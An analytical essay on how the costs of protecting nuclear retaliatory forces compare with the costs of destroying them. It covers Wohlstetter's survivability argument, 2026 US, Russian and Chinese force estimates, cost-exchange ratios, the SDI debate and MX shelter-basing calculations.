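# Attacking or Protecting Nuclear Retaliatory Forces: How the Costs Compare

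## Nuclear retaliatory forces and how they survive attack

Nine states have nuclear weapons: the United States, Russia, China, France, the United Kingdom, India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea. Together they held about 12,187 warheads in January 2026, according to *World nuclear forces* (Kristensen and Korda, 2026), a chapter in the yearbook of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI). About 9,745 of these were in military stockpiles, available for use, and the United States and Russia owned about 83 per cent of those. Governments justify the weapons chiefly by deterrence, which means discouraging an attack by keeping the ability to do terrible harm in return.

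A rival that wants to escape this harm can try to destroy the weapons before their owner uses them. Strategists call an attack on an opponent's nuclear weapons, rather than its cities, counterforce. The opening attack is a first strike, and retaliation with the surviving weapons is a second strike. Here, the disarming side is the state that tries to destroy the other's nuclear forces, and the retaliating side is the state whose forces are the target. "Attacker" and "defender" would be confusing because the labels would switch once missile defences are involved.

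A country protecting its retaliatory forces buys shelters, trucks and submarines, while a country seeking to destroy those forces buys accurate missiles and the sensors to aim them. Which side has to spend more is an old question, and a large lead in AI might change the answer.

### Why survivors matter more than totals

The best-known argument for counting the weapons that would survive an attack came from Albert Wohlstetter's *The Delicate Balance of Terror* (1958). Wohlstetter was an analyst at RAND, an American research institute with close ties to the US Air Force. He wrote a year after the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first satellite. American officials had responded with more bombers and rockets. Many commentators thought peace was safe anyway, because once both sides had hydrogen bombs, an attack by either would be suicide.

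Wohlstetter thought both reactions relied on the wrong count. Aircraft and missiles on the ground are easy to wreck, and one outdated bomb from an obsolete bomber might destroy many modern ones. A state could therefore have as many weapons as its rival and lose almost all of them within hours. Deterrence depends on the ability to strike back after an attack.

He tested this on an example from the journalist Richard Rovere, who had written that a state with ten thousand warheads would be insane to attack one with ten hydrogen bombs and ten old bombers. Wohlstetter assumed the ten bombers were at ten separate places, in shelters strong enough to survive anywhere outside the bomb crater. Each bomber would still have only about a one-in-a-million chance of surviving. If the attacker aims a thousand warheads at each bomber, each warhead needs only about a 1.4 per cent chance of destroying it to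 produce that result, since 0.986 multiplied by itself a thousand times is roughly one in a million.

The strength of a nuclear deterrent depends on the number of surviving warheads, meaning those the retaliating side can expect to be usable after a first strike. A state with 1,000 warheads, each with a 1 per cent chance of surviving, can expect to keep ten. A state with 100 warheads, each with a 50 per cent chance, can expect to keep fifty, so by this measure it has the stronger deterrent.

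Survival is also only one of six hurdles on Wohlstetter's list. A retaliatory force must

- operate safely and affordably in peacetime,
- survive the attack,
- receive the order to fire,
- have the range to reach enemy territory,
- get through the enemy's defences,
- destroy its targets despite shelters or evacuation.

A force that fails at any one of these tasks deters nobody, and a design that helps with one task can make another harder. Small missiles, for instance, are easier to hide but carry fewer decoys for getting past defences.

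Wohlstetter's distinction has held up better than his warning that the United States might lack the power to deter at critical moments in the 1960s. Lieber and Press, two political scientists who argue that counterforce has since become much more effective, accept that the common belief in a nuclear stalemate was correct for the later decades of the Cold War. By then the United States had the sheltered missiles and missile submarines that were only prospects when Wohlstetter wrote.

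### Silos, trucks, submarines and bombers

To destroy a nuclear weapon in a first strike, an attacker must find it, reach it before it moves or fires, and do enough damage to it. A review of Lieber and Press's work, published by the scholarly forum H-Diplo/ISSF, lists the traditional protections as hardening, concealment and redundancy (having more weapons than an attacker can deal with). Movement and quick launch also protect weapons. The four main kinds of force rely on these protections to very different degrees.

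A silo is a lidded concrete shaft in the ground that holds one intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM). Silos are easy to find. The Federation of American Scientists (FAS), a research group that publishes yearly estimates of nuclear forces, maps them with commercial satellite pictures. They are also easy for a state with long-range missiles to reach, because they cannot move. But they are difficult to destroy, because an explosion must be closer to a hardened silo to do enough damage, so the attacker needs better accuracy, a bigger bomb or several tries. Wohlstetter illustrated the scale of this effect with cities, calculating that five half-megaton weapons might kill half of an unsheltered population of 900,000, but that about sixty would be necessary if the people had shelters that resisted a pressure of 100 pounds per square inch.

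The spacing of silos matters as much as their hardening. The silos in China's new fields stand about three kilometres apart, according to *Chinese nuclear weapons, 2026*, the FAS estimate by Kristensen, Korda and colleagues (2026). As Wohlstetter pointed out, dispersal meant to use up enemy weapons requires only a gap between sites wider than the reach of one bomb, not oceans between them. Each silo then becomes a separate aim point, a place the attacker must hit because a weapon is, or may be, there.

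Mobile missiles survive mainly by being hard to locate. A heavy truck can carry and launch an ICBM, and some states have put missiles on trains. These launchers have little protection against blast, so they are easy to destroy once located, but they can move while the warhead is on its way. The attacker must either watch a launcher continuously or attack the whole area where it might be, which is called a barrage.

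This protection works only for launchers that have left their bases. Parked launchers are easy to count, and Kristensen and colleagues estimated from the garages on China's bases that it has about 28 DF-41 mobile missile launchers. China also hides launchers in mountain tunnels and trains their crews to survive. In a November 2021 exercise, a commander learned that an enemy missile would kill his battalion in five minutes and ordered an immediate launch instead of the usual evacuation. Kristensen and colleagues conclude that even a large nuclear power could not stop China from retaliating with at least some missiles, but they give no calculation to support this judgement and do not say how many missiles they mean.

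Ballistic-missile submarines are the best concealed retaliatory forces. They carry their missiles under the ocean for weeks at a time, and an attacker must locate each boat, stay close enough to attack it and sink it before it fires. A boat in harbour lacks this protection, so the number at sea matters more than the size of the fleet. The United States has 14 boats. *United States Nuclear Weapons 2026* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2026) estimates that eight to ten are usually at sea, with four or five of those in their patrol areas and ready to fire. An average patrol lasts 77 days.

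Submarines have two weaknesses. One is communication, Wohlstetter's third hurdle. An order must reach a hidden boat, and the enemy may jam the signal or destroy the centre that sends it. The other is that each boat carries many warheads, so losing one boat loses them all. An American submarine carries about 90, and Britain keeps a single boat at sea with about 40. If that boat has a nine in ten chance of surviving, the expected number of surviving warheads at sea is 36, but either all 40 survive or none do.

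Of the four, bombers are the most exposed on the ground and the most flexible in the air. Their bases are few, large and well known, and they escape attack by taking off in time or scattering to other airfields. Many people in 1958 believed that a third of American strategic bombers were always in the air and ready for combat. Wohlstetter found that, according to the public record, they averaged only 31 flying hours a month, about four per cent of the time, including flights without bombs. Today neither American nor Russian bombers normally carry nuclear weapons. Since 2019 American crews have practised moving between many small airfields in a crisis, which gives an enemy more targets to hit. Kristensen and colleagues note that an enemy with enough long-range weapons could still strike many of these airfields at once.

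The United States has kept land-based missiles, submarines and bombers, known as the triad, since the early 1960s. One argument for paying for all three is that a breakthrough against one, such as a reliable way to track submarines, would leave the other two able to retaliate.

### Launching before the attack lands

A missile in a silo can also survive if it is launched before enemy warheads arrive. Under a policy of launch on warning, a state fires its missiles once its sensors detect an incoming attack. Satellites pick up the heat of the attacking missiles as they rise, and ground radars then confirm their track. Russia and the United States both require two independent methods of detection before they treat an attack as real. Kristensen and Korda report an American assessment that China is building a similar system, with satellites that can reportedly detect an ICBM within 90 seconds of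 launch and alert a command centre within three to four minutes.

Russia's 2024 policy allows it to use nuclear weapons if it receives reliable data that ballistic missiles are on their way. Its silo and submarine missiles are ready to launch within minutes, according to *Russian nuclear weapons, 2026* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2026). Worldwide, states keep about 2,100 to 2,200 warheads on high alert, nearly all Russian or American.

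Launching on warning is a serious obstacle for the disarming side, because its warheads may hit empty silos. The disarming side can respond by shortening the warning time, for example by firing from submarines close to the coast, or by attacking the sensors and command posts first. The retaliating side risks launching by mistake. Bombers can take off on suspicion and turn back, as Wohlstetter observed, but nobody can reliably recall a missile. A leader has only minutes to decide, and a false alarm could start a nuclear war.

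How far China has moved toward launch on warning is uncertain. The Pentagon sees China's new silos, satellites and drills as signs of this shift. Kristensen and colleagues argue that the same evidence fits a plan to disperse and launch quickly in a crisis without firing on warning. They also find little sign that China has abandoned its pledge never to use nuclear weapons first.

### American, Russian and Chinese forces in 2026

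Outside estimates of these forces have become less reliable. New START, the treaty that limited deployed American and Russian warheads, expired in February 2026, and Russia had released no data under it since September 2022. China has never published the size of its arsenal. The warhead figures below are SIPRI's for January 2026. The split of land-based missiles between silos and mobile launchers comes from the FAS paper on American forces and two FAS tables, *Russian nuclear forces, 2026* (2026) and *Chinese nuclear forces, 2026* (2026). "Deployed" warheads are those on missiles or at bases with operational forces.

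| | United States | Russia | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warheads in military stockpile | 3,700 | 4,400 | 620 |
| Deployed warheads | 1,770 | 1,796 | about 34 |
| ICBM silos | 450 (400 with missiles) | 126 | 343 (many perhaps empty) |
| Mobile ICBM launchers | 0 | 198 | 132 |
| Missile submarines (maximum missiles) | 14 (280) | 13 (208) | 6 (72) |
| Nuclear-capable bombers | 65 | 60 | 20 |

China now has more ICBM launchers than the United States or Russia, but only about a seventh as many warheads as Russia. The Pentagon believes that China has loaded more than 100 of the 320 silos in its three new fields, though the FAS researchers found no widespread loading in commercial satellite pictures. Some of Russia's silos may be empty too, since one regiment appears to have removed its old missiles to make room for new ones. The table leaves out about 300 Chinese mobile launchers for the DF-26,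 a regional missile. Perhaps a third of these launchers have a nuclear role.

The three states also differ in whether they keep warheads on their missiles in peacetime. Most American and Russian long-range missiles carry their warheads. China keeps nearly all of its warheads in storage, at regional sites and a hardened central site in the Qinling mountains, so most of its launchers would be unarmed in a surprise peacetime attack. Kristensen and colleagues think such an attack is unlikely, and expect that rising tension would give China time to mount the warheads on its missiles.

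### Why cost enters

Almost none of these protections is absolute, since a rich enough state can afford a very large attack. Enough accurate warheads will destroy any number of silos, a large enough barrage will cover the roads where the trucks are driving, and a navy with enough ships and sensors could in principle follow every submarine. Joseph Alsop, another commentator of the 1950s, had argued that a first strike was "astronomically difficult" because it would have to hit some 400 American bases in the NATO countries almost simultaneously. Wohlstetter answered that the true number was less than a tenth of that, and that even a thousand or more missile firings would not be out of proportion to the budgets of the great powers.

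The retaliating side can respond by buying more protection, so the relevant comparison is what Wohlstetter described as "the extra costs to the enemy of canceling an additional expenditure of our own". Analysts now express it as a cost-exchange ratio. In his example, a squadron of heavy bombers, with its tankers and other equipment, cost perhaps $500 million over five years. One Soviet missile, at perhaps $16 million, might destroy the whole squadron if the squadron had no other protection. That is a ratio of about 31 to one in favor of the disarming side. After allowing for missiles that fail or miss, Wohlstetter still put the advantage at ten to one or better, which corresponds to using about three missiles on each squadron. Spreading the bombers over more bases would not remove this advantage, because an extra base costs far more than the weapon needed to destroy it.

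Parked bombers are still poor value for their owners because they are vulnerable to attack. According to *Russian nuclear forces, 2026*, Ukrainian drones probably destroyed seven of Russia's Tu-95 strategic bombers in June 2025.

Any such comparison is only as reliable as its cost estimates, and estimates for weapons have a poor record. Wohlstetter's colleagues found one missile whose estimated cost had risen from about $35,000 in 1949 to some $2 million in 1957. The new American ICBM, Sentinel, will cost about 81 per cent more than originally projected. The FAS researchers attribute part of the overrun to the silos, which the Air Force had planned to refurbish but now has to rebuild. According to a press report they cite, the Air Force is considering prefabricated silos, which would presumably be cheaper but less resistant to attack.

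The ten-to-one figure also applies only to bombers standing in the open. Wohlstetter expected sheltered and dispersed Minuteman missiles to do well even against missiles fired from the sea, and he saw a particular advantage in the Polaris submarines, which would be both mobile and concealed. An attacker would have to find a submarine before using a $16 million missile against it.

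## What a cost-exchange ratio measures

Applying Wohlstetter's comparison of bombers and missiles to silos, trucks and submarines requires an exact rule. Suppose the retaliating side spends one more dollar on survival, which slightly raises the number of surviving warheads. The cost-exchange ratio is the number of dollars the disarming side must then spend to bring that number back to its old level. A ratio above 1 favours survival, because the disarming side must spend more than a dollar to cancel each dollar, and a ratio below 1 favours disarming. Wohlstetter's parked bombers, with a ten-to-one cost advantage for the attacker, have a ratio of about 0.1.

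In symbols, let x be the retaliating side's spending and y the disarming side's. S rises with x and falls with y, so

ratio = (rise in S per extra dollar of x) ÷ (fall in S per extra dollar of y)

or, in calculus, −(∂S/∂x) ÷ (∂S/∂y). This is a slope. It describes the next dollar each side spends, given the forces they have now, and it can change as those forces grow.

### An invented example

Suppose the retaliating side has 100 silos, each holding a missile with one warhead. A silo and its missile cost $100 million. The disarming side pays $40 million for each warhead it can deliver, and each warhead has an 80 per cent chance of destroying the silo it is aimed at. If two warheads are aimed at each silo, each missile has a 4 per cent chance of surviving (0.2 × 0.2), so S is 4. *Costs of Strikes Between Vulnerable Missile Forces*, a Los Alamos paper (Canavan, 1997), uses the same formula,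 which multiplies the number of warheads under attack by the chance of surviving one shot raised to the power of the number of shots per missile. The formula assumes that the shots succeed or fail independently and that no missile is launched before the attacking warheads arrive.

Now the retaliating side builds four more silos for $400 million. The disarming side aims two warheads at each, eight in all, but the added silos still raise S to 4.16. To remove the extra 0.16, it must aim a third warhead at some of the silos. Each third warhead cuts the expected survivors at one silo from 0.04 to 0.008, a reduction of 0.032, so five are enough. The disarming side has spent $520 million on 13 warheads to offset $400 million of silos, so the ratio is 1.3.

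Keeping the same percentage of silos alive would take only eight warheads. The attacker needs another five because deterrence depends on the number of warheads that survive to retaliate. As the target force grows, the attacker has to destroy a larger share of it to keep that number from rising.

### Where the idea came from

Analysts worked out this kind of sum for a different problem, which was whether interceptors could protect cities more cheaply than an enemy could add missiles. Defending cities was difficult because the attacker moves last and can see which cities have interceptors. It can then overwhelm the interceptors at one of those cities or attack only the undefended ones.

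In the late 1950s, Robert Prim and Thornton Read of Bell Telephone Laboratories concluded that the defender should spread its interceptors so that the attacker can expect the same damage per missile at every defended city. Suppose one city is worth 60 units and another 20. If the attacker needs six missiles to destroy the larger city and two to destroy the smaller, it gets ten units per missile at either. If the defender moves interceptors so that the larger city takes seven missiles and the smaller only one, the smaller city yields 20 units per missile, making it the better target. *Damage Limiting* (1964), a Pentagon analysis, described the method as requiring the attacker to use a set number of missiles for each target.

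A cost-exchange ratio is the extra amount a defender must spend to save the same share of the country when the enemy adds a missile, divided by the price of that missile. Prim-Read theory made it possible to calculate this ratio because the defender no longer had to guess the attacker's plan. Analysts could work out the cheapest defence that would save a given share of the country from an attack of a given size, then how much more that defence would cost against one more missile. In the 1960s, adding missiles was cheaper than defending against them, which helped persuade the United States to accept tight limits on missile defence.

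The question came up again in March 1983, when President Reagan announced the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), a programme to stop Soviet missiles with weapons on the ground and in space. In a speech in Philadelphia on 20 February 1985, his arms control adviser, Paul Nitze, set three conditions for deploying any such system. According to Michael Krepon's *Nitze's Strategic Concept* (Arms Control Wonk, 2010), the defences had to be feasible, able to survive being attacked, and "cost-effective at the margin", meaning that an extra unit of defence had to cost less than an extra unit of nuclear offence. If the technologies failed these tests, Nitze said, "we are not about to deploy them".

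The cost condition addressed an obvious Soviet response to SDI, which was to build more missiles. The State Department's *Editorial Note* on the speech reproduces a private note that Kenneth Dam, the deputy secretary of state, dictated a week later. Dam wrote that the Soviets were arguing that SDI would force them to build up their missiles instead of reducing them. That threat is credible only if extra missiles cost less than the defences needed to stop them.

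Krepon also sees a political purpose in the criteria. Opponents of arms control inside the administration wanted ambitious defences partly because these would block a treaty. Nitze gave them a test that sounded like common sense and that, in Krepon's view, their plans could not pass.

Supporters of SDI disputed the premise. The Heritage Foundation's *In the Key Battle of Comparative Costs, Strategic Defense Is a Winner* (1985) argued that costs keep changing with technology and doctrine, and that the ratio was no longer a sound reason to oppose the programme. It also cited a Soviet claim that effective countermeasures would cost only 1 or 2 per cent as much as the defence. If that held for each extra dollar of defence, the ratio would be between 50 and 100.

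Between 1984 and 1986, a RAND team made a detailed estimate of the cost-exchange ratio, using a method that Donohue (1994) described in *Star Wars*. The team designed defences of several sizes, simulated Soviet attacks of about 4,000 to more than 23,000 warheads, and calculated how much of the American targets' value would survive. It then plotted American defence costs against Soviet attack costs, with one line for each level of survival, and took the slope of each line as the ratio.

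The ratios ranged from 1.5 to 5.8, so the United States would have spent between $1.50 and $5.80 to cancel each dollar of Soviet warheads. This was far below the Soviet claim but still failed Nitze's test, even though the team had assumed that the defence could tell warheads from decoys perfectly. Of the variations the team tried, only an interceptor weighing 30 kilograms instead of 400 brought the ratio below 1. That supports Heritage's point that new technology can change the ratio, although nobody had yet built such an interceptor.

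A defence can pass the test because it is cheap to expand, yet still be ruinously expensive to build in the first place. The test matters much less for a small shield against an accidental launch, because the defender is not trying to win an arms race.

### Why "offence" and "defence" change places

In Nitze's debate, offence means a missile flying toward a city and defence means the interceptor that tries to stop it. If offence is cheaper, warheads get through, so a state that has suffered a first strike can still retaliate.

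In a counterforce attack, the missiles that destroy silos are the offence, and the state that builds more silos is defending. "Offence is cheaper" then means that retaliation fails, whereas in the debate over missile defence it means that the deterrent is safe.

A state that wants to disarm its rival could also buy both kinds of weapon: accurate missiles to destroy most of the silos, and interceptors to stop whatever the rival fires back. It would be the offence at the start of the war and the defence half an hour later. The terms "disarming side" and "retaliating side" describe each state's aim, which stays the same throughout. RAND's figures fit this scale without conversion when the interceptors belong to the disarming side. At a ratio of 5.8, that side would pay $5.80 to cancel each dollar the retaliating side spends on extra warheads. Some writers divide the attacker's cost by the defender's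 instead, which would make the same result about 0.17.

### Figures that look like the ratio

The simplest way to describe a counterforce attack is to count the warheads it uses for each one it destroys. In the invented example, 200 warheads destroy 96, or about 2.1 for each one destroyed. This count leaves out prices, so a trade that looks bad for the disarming side may not be. If that side's warheads cost $10 million each instead of $40 million, it would still use 2.1 per warhead destroyed, but the cost-exchange ratio would fall from 1.3 to about 0.33.

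Using average cost is a subtler mistake. Suppose the disarming side spent $12 billion on developing its missile and building a command network, and then $8 billion on 200 warheads. The average warhead cost $100 million. Applying that figure to the 13 extra warheads gives a ratio of 3.25, which makes survival look far cheaper than it is. The $12 billion has already been spent, so each extra warhead costs $40 million and the ratio is still 1.3. Real estimates show similar gaps. For a defence that would save 70 per cent of American industry, *Damage Limiting* put the ratio at 0.9 at the margin and 3.3 in total.

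A government deciding whether to try to disarm a rival at all has to consider total costs, so it must count the $12 billion. It can use marginal cost to predict what will happen once both sides are in an arms race.

Nor does the ratio measure which side has more money. Suppose the disarming side can spend $10 billion a year and the retaliating side $2 billion, enough for 20 new silos a year. At a ratio of 1.3, the disarming side needs $2.6 billion a year to cancel them. The ratio favours the retaliating side, but the disarming side can hold S at 4 indefinitely and have $7.4 billion a year left over. It would fall behind only if the ratio rose above 5, the ratio of the two budgets. So a favourable cost-exchange ratio protects a poorer state only when it exceeds the ratio of the richer state's budget to its own.

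The gap in wealth also affects what the poorer state should buy. In *Optimum Allocation of Effort for Deterrence*, a memorandum for the US Navy, Phipps and Karp (1962) worked out how a state should divide its budget among retaliatory forces when its enemy can see the choice and respond. For fixed forces such as silos, they found that a state facing a much bigger spender should give less priority to cheap warheads and more to making its weapons hard to destroy.

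A cost-exchange ratio measures the cost of continuing the contest, but whether a government will pay that cost is a political decision. A small state that thinks its existence depends on its missiles may spend a huge share of its income on them, while a rich country's legislature may refuse to fund an endless contest that the country could easily afford.

Finally, "cost" in nuclear studies does not always mean money. Canavan compared the costs of striking first and striking second, measuring them by the damage a state suffers and the damage it fails to inflict.

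### What makes the ratio hard to state

The answer depends on how many survivors would be enough to deter. The table uses the same 100 silos and prices as before, and changes only the number of warheads the disarming side aims at each silo.

| Warheads per silo | Surviving warheads | Warheads needed to cancel one new silo | Cost-exchange ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 2.25 | 0.9 |
| 2 | 4 | 3.25 | 1.3 |
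| 3 | 0.8 | 4.25 | 1.7 |

A disarming side that would accept 20 warheads in retaliation has a favourable ratio. If it wants fewer than one, it pays almost twice as much to cancel each new silo. RAND's estimates show the same pattern: for the defence that relied only on interceptors, the ratio was about 2.5 when the aim was to save 15 per cent of the target value, and about 5 when the aim was 90 per cent. Anyone who quotes a single ratio has therefore assumed an answer to what deters, and strategists disagree about that.

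Large fixed costs cause a different problem. Phipps and Karp called them "prices of admission" and noted that the retaliating side can exploit them. Suppose it owns a few missile trucks, and the enemy would need an expensive new network of sensors to find them. The enemy may decide that so few trucks don't justify the cost. The retaliating side can then add trucks without the enemy responding, until there are enough to justify the network. Up to that point the enemy cancels none of the trucks, so the ratio has no meaningful value.

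Donohue's team excluded research and development costs for both sides because it could find no reasonable basis for estimating them. It also excluded what the Soviet Union had already spent on missiles, although this put the United States at a disadvantage because almost none of its defence was in place. Unit cost also depends on how many units a factory has already made. The team assumed that it would fall by 10 per cent each time total production doubled. When the team assumed 5 per cent instead, the ratio rose by about half at high levels of survival.

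Military equipment also often has several uses. Suppose the retaliating side spends $1 billion on more trucks and the disarming side answers with $2 billion of satellites, which its army and navy also want for following tanks and ships. The ratio is 2 if all of the satellites' cost counts toward finding the trucks, but 0.2 if only a tenth does. Either figure is defensible, depending on what the disarming side would have bought anyway.

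Prices are often secret as well. RAND could estimate American costs only because defence companies gave it confidential data, and it had no comparable source for the Soviet Union. Many supporters of SDI assumed that a Soviet missile cost as much per kilogram as the MX, a large American ICBM. But the price of the MX included its whole development cost, spread over only 100 missiles, so the assumption made Soviet missiles look expensive and missile defence look like a bargain. Donohue's team instead used the prices of a wide range of American missiles.

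That still values Soviet weapons at American prices, as the Pentagon had done in *A Summary Study of Strategic Offensive and Defensive Forces* (1964). Wages, materials and efficiency differ between countries, and exchange rates may not reflect those differences. Glenn Kent, an American general who applied Prim-Read theory in the 1960s, first estimated that saving 90 per cent of the American population would cost $1.70 for each dollar of Soviet missiles. When he replaced the official exchange rate with a more realistic one, the figure rose to about $6. Similarly, the ratio in the silo example doubles to 2.6 if the retaliating side can build a silo and missile for $50 million at home.

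### Paying for each target or for each area

The silo example assumes that the disarming side knows where every missile is. That side pays for warheads and must buy more for each silo its opponent adds. Against hidden weapons, it pays mainly for sensors, whose cost depends on how large an area they must watch and for how long.

Phipps and Karp based their analysis on the difference between two kinds of vulnerability. They called a force "numerically vulnerable" if a given amount of enemy spending destroys the same number of weapons regardless of the force's size, as with silos under missile attack. A force is "percentage vulnerable" if the same spending destroys a fixed percentage of it. Their main example of this was the Polaris missile submarine. A given amount of searching gives the same chance of finding any one boat, so it finds the same share of a fleet of ten as of a fleet of forty.

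Let b be the number of warheads the retaliating side gets per dollar, and a the effectiveness of the disarming side's dollars. With x and y as before, their formulas are

- for a visible force, S = b·x·e^(−a·y/x)
- for a hidden force, S = b·x·e^(−a·y)

In the visible case, the disarming side's spending is divided by x because it has to spread its warheads over all the targets. In the hidden case, the spending is not divided because one search covers everything in the area. Holding S constant turns these formulas into cost-exchange ratios, which are y/x + 1/a for the visible force and 1/(a·x) for the hidden force.

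The second ratio falls as the force grows. Suppose the retaliating side has 100 missile trucks at $100 million each, and every $10 billion the disarming side spends on search halves the number that survive. After $20 billion, 25 trucks survive. If the retaliating side adds four trucks for $400 million, the disarming side must spend about $570 million more on search to bring the number of survivors back to 25, a ratio of about 1.4. Now suppose there are 400 trucks and the disarming side has spent $40 billion to reduce the survivors to 25. Offsetting four more trucks then takes only about $140 million of extra search, a ratio of about 0.36.

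The opposite is true of silos. If the disarming side in the earlier example wants to keep S at 4, the ratio is still 1.3 at 400 silos and rises to 1.7 above 500. Planners could therefore hope to exhaust an attacker by adding fixed targets, as in the American proposal to hide MX missiles among thousands of shelters.

A state with hidden forces does better by making the search harder. If the owner of the 100 trucks spends $1 billion on roads, fuel and crews so that they can use twice as much territory, the same sensors cover the area half as well, and 50 trucks survive instead of 25. The disarming side must spend another $20 billion to restore the old result, so the ratio is 20. Moving the trucks often also makes the search harder. If a truck moves every few hours, a day-old picture of it is useless, and looking every ten minutes takes 144 times as many looks as looking once a day.

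The distinction is clearer in the formulas than in real forces. The disarming side needs a weapon for each truck it finds, and that part of its cost grows with the number of trucks. Phipps and Karp accepted that some forces are a mixture. A Polaris submarine is hard to find, but if the enemy has interceptors, how many of the submarine's missiles get through depends on the numbers of missiles and interceptors.

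They also found that judging each force by its own ratio can mislead. When the enemy is rich enough, the best mix can include fixed missiles that the enemy destroys completely, because it spends money on them that it would otherwise have spent searching for hidden forces. For hidden forces alone, the number of kinds worth having depends on the enemy's budget, not the owner's, so even a poor state facing a rich one should buy several kinds, and fewer of each. This result assumes that each kind needs a separate search system and that neither side pays a fixed cost to get started. A state that can afford only one submarine programme may be unable to buy several kinds.

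## Shelters, decoys and extra warheads

A silo is easy to find, and a missile truck is hard to find only while it is away from its base. In the late 1970s the American government considered combining the two approaches by building thousands of concrete shelters in plain view and putting missiles in only a few of them. An attacker would know where every shelter was but not which ones held missiles, so it would have to attack them all.

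Suppose the retaliating side puts ten missiles in ten shelters. An attacker with fifty perfect warheads can destroy every missile and have forty warheads left. If the retaliating side instead scatters the ten missiles at random among 100 shelters, the fifty warheads destroy half the shelters and, on average, five missiles. The ninety empty shelters work as decoys because destroying one uses up a warhead, just as destroying an occupied one does. China may be leaving some of its new silos empty for this reason.

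The American plan was a response to better Soviet missiles. The United States had 1,054 ICBMs in silos, and American officials expected that by the early or mid-1980s the Soviet Union would be able to destroy more than 90 per cent of them with about a third of its ICBM warheads. Thicker concrete could no longer protect the silos. The Air Force wanted the MX, a more accurate missile with ten warheads, and a way of basing it that would survive such an attack.

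### The 1979 estimate

Soule and Davison (1979), in *The MX Missile and Multiple Protective Structure Basing*, estimated the cost for the Congressional Budget Office (CBO), which analyses spending plans for the US Congress. They assumed that the United States wanted 1,000 surviving warheads, enough to destroy most Soviet industrial targets. They also assumed that the Soviet Union would make no special effort to respond and would keep to the limits of SALT II, an arms treaty that the two governments signed in June 1979. It would then have 820 multiple-warhead ICBMs, carrying 5,928 warheads that could each be aimed at a different target.

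An Air Force computer model searched for the cheapest mix of missiles and shelters that would meet the goal. The result was 310 MX missiles in 5,500 shelters, and the arithmetic behind it is short:

1. The United States keeps 744 older missiles in silos. The Soviet Union aims two warheads at each of them, which uses 1,488.
2. The other 4,440 warheads go to the shelters, one to each.
3. About 85 per cent of these, or 3,774, work properly, and 98 per cent of those destroy their shelters. That makes about 3,700 shelters destroyed.
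4. The 1,800 shelters still standing are 33 per cent of the total, so about 33 per cent of the MX missiles survive. That is roughly 100 missiles with 1,000 warheads.

The whole system would cost $34.7 billion in 1980 dollars. Development would cost $7.1 billion, the shelters, roads and other base equipment $17.0 billion, the missiles $5.2 billion, and twelve and a half years of operation $5.4 billion. The total excludes the 3,100 nuclear warheads because their price was secret.

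The shelters would be weaker than silos because each one had only to use up a warhead, not survive a direct attack. The plan put them 7,000 feet (about two kilometres) apart so that no single explosion could destroy two.

### The price of one more shelter

Let W be the number of warheads aimed at the shelters, H the number of shelters, and k the chance that a warhead destroys its shelter, which is about 0.83 in the CBO case. As long as W is no larger than H, each warhead goes to a different shelter, and the share of missiles that survive is

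1 − k × W/H

With k and the number of missiles fixed, the number of survivors depends only on W/H, the number of warheads per shelter. If the United States adds 100 shelters, the Soviet Union can restore the old result by adding 100 × W/H warheads. So the cost-exchange ratio is

ratio = (W ÷ H) × (price of a warhead ÷ price of a shelter)

More accurate warheads would leave fewer survivors, but because the chance k has dropped out, they would not change the number of shelters needed to offset each extra warhead.

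In the CBO case W/H is 4,440 ÷ 5,500, or 0.81, so the Soviet Union would need 81 new warheads to offset 100 new shelters. At $2.6 million per extra shelter, the two sides would break even if a Soviet warhead cost about $3.2 million. Bracken (1982), in *MX Missile Basing and ABM Defenses*, used $3 million per extra shelter, which would raise the break-even point to about $3.7 million.

Soule and Davison's only price for Soviet weapons was an American estimate. In 1974 Defense Secretary James Schlesinger told a Senate subcommittee that 1,000 SS-19 missiles with six warheads each would cost about $30 billion, or $47 billion in 1980 dollars. That is nearly $8 million per warhead, including a share of the missile. At that price the ratio is about 2.5, comfortably in favour of survival.

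The estimate is a weak basis for the ratio, though, because it is an average price and the ratio depends on the price of the next warhead. If the next warhead cost $4 million, the ratio would fall to about 1.2.

### How the Soviet Union could have answered

Soule and Davison also estimated what several possible arms races would cost the United States. In each case the Soviet Union adds warheads, and the United States buys the cheapest mix of shelters and missiles that still leaves 1,000 survivors. The last column shows the extra American cost per extra Soviet warhead.

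| Soviet response | Soviet warheads | Shelters | MX missiles | US cost (billions) | Extra US cost per added warhead |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5,928 | 5,500 | 310 | $34.7 | – |
| New ten-warhead missiles within SALT II | 8,200 | 7,700 | 360 | $41.2 | $2.9 million |
| 1,400 missiles instead of 820 | 9,100 | 8,900 | 380 | $44.6 | $3.1 million |
| 820 missiles with more, smaller warheads | 15,000 | 13,800 | 420 | $47.8 | $1.4 million |
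| 1,400 missiles with more, smaller warheads | 23,000 | 21,000 | 520 | $62.5 | $1.6 million |

Against large warheads, the United States would pay about $3 million to cancel one that might cost the Soviet Union up to $8 million. Smaller warheads are harder to counter. The largest Soviet missile, the SS-18, had flown with up to ten warheads of at least 600 kilotons each. By one estimate it could lift 25 warheads of 200 kilotons. Dividing a missile's payload among more, smaller warheads, known as fractionation, would have given the Soviet Union some 15,000 warheads without any extra missiles.

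The American cost per warhead falls in this case because smaller explosions would let the shelters stand 4,000 feet apart, which cuts the price of an extra shelter to $1.8 million. The Soviet cost also falls, because the missiles already exist and only the warheads are new, but Soule and Davison gave no figure for it. The Air Force told them that the Soviet Union would pay more than the United States in either case. They concluded, more cautiously, that Soviet costs "would appear to be similar to or greater than" American ones. At about one warhead per shelter, adding shelters would be cheaper than adding warheads only if a small warhead cost more than about $1.8 million, and nobody outside the Soviet Union could have been sure that it did.

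Fractionation also posed technical problems. The Soviet Union would have had to develop the warheads and flight-test the missiles with their new loads. Accuracy tends to decline as a missile releases one warhead after another, and a smaller warhead must land closer to its target to destroy it. Still, Soule and Davison calculated that a 200-kiloton warhead landing within 500 feet of a shelter would have more than a 90 per cent chance of destroying it.

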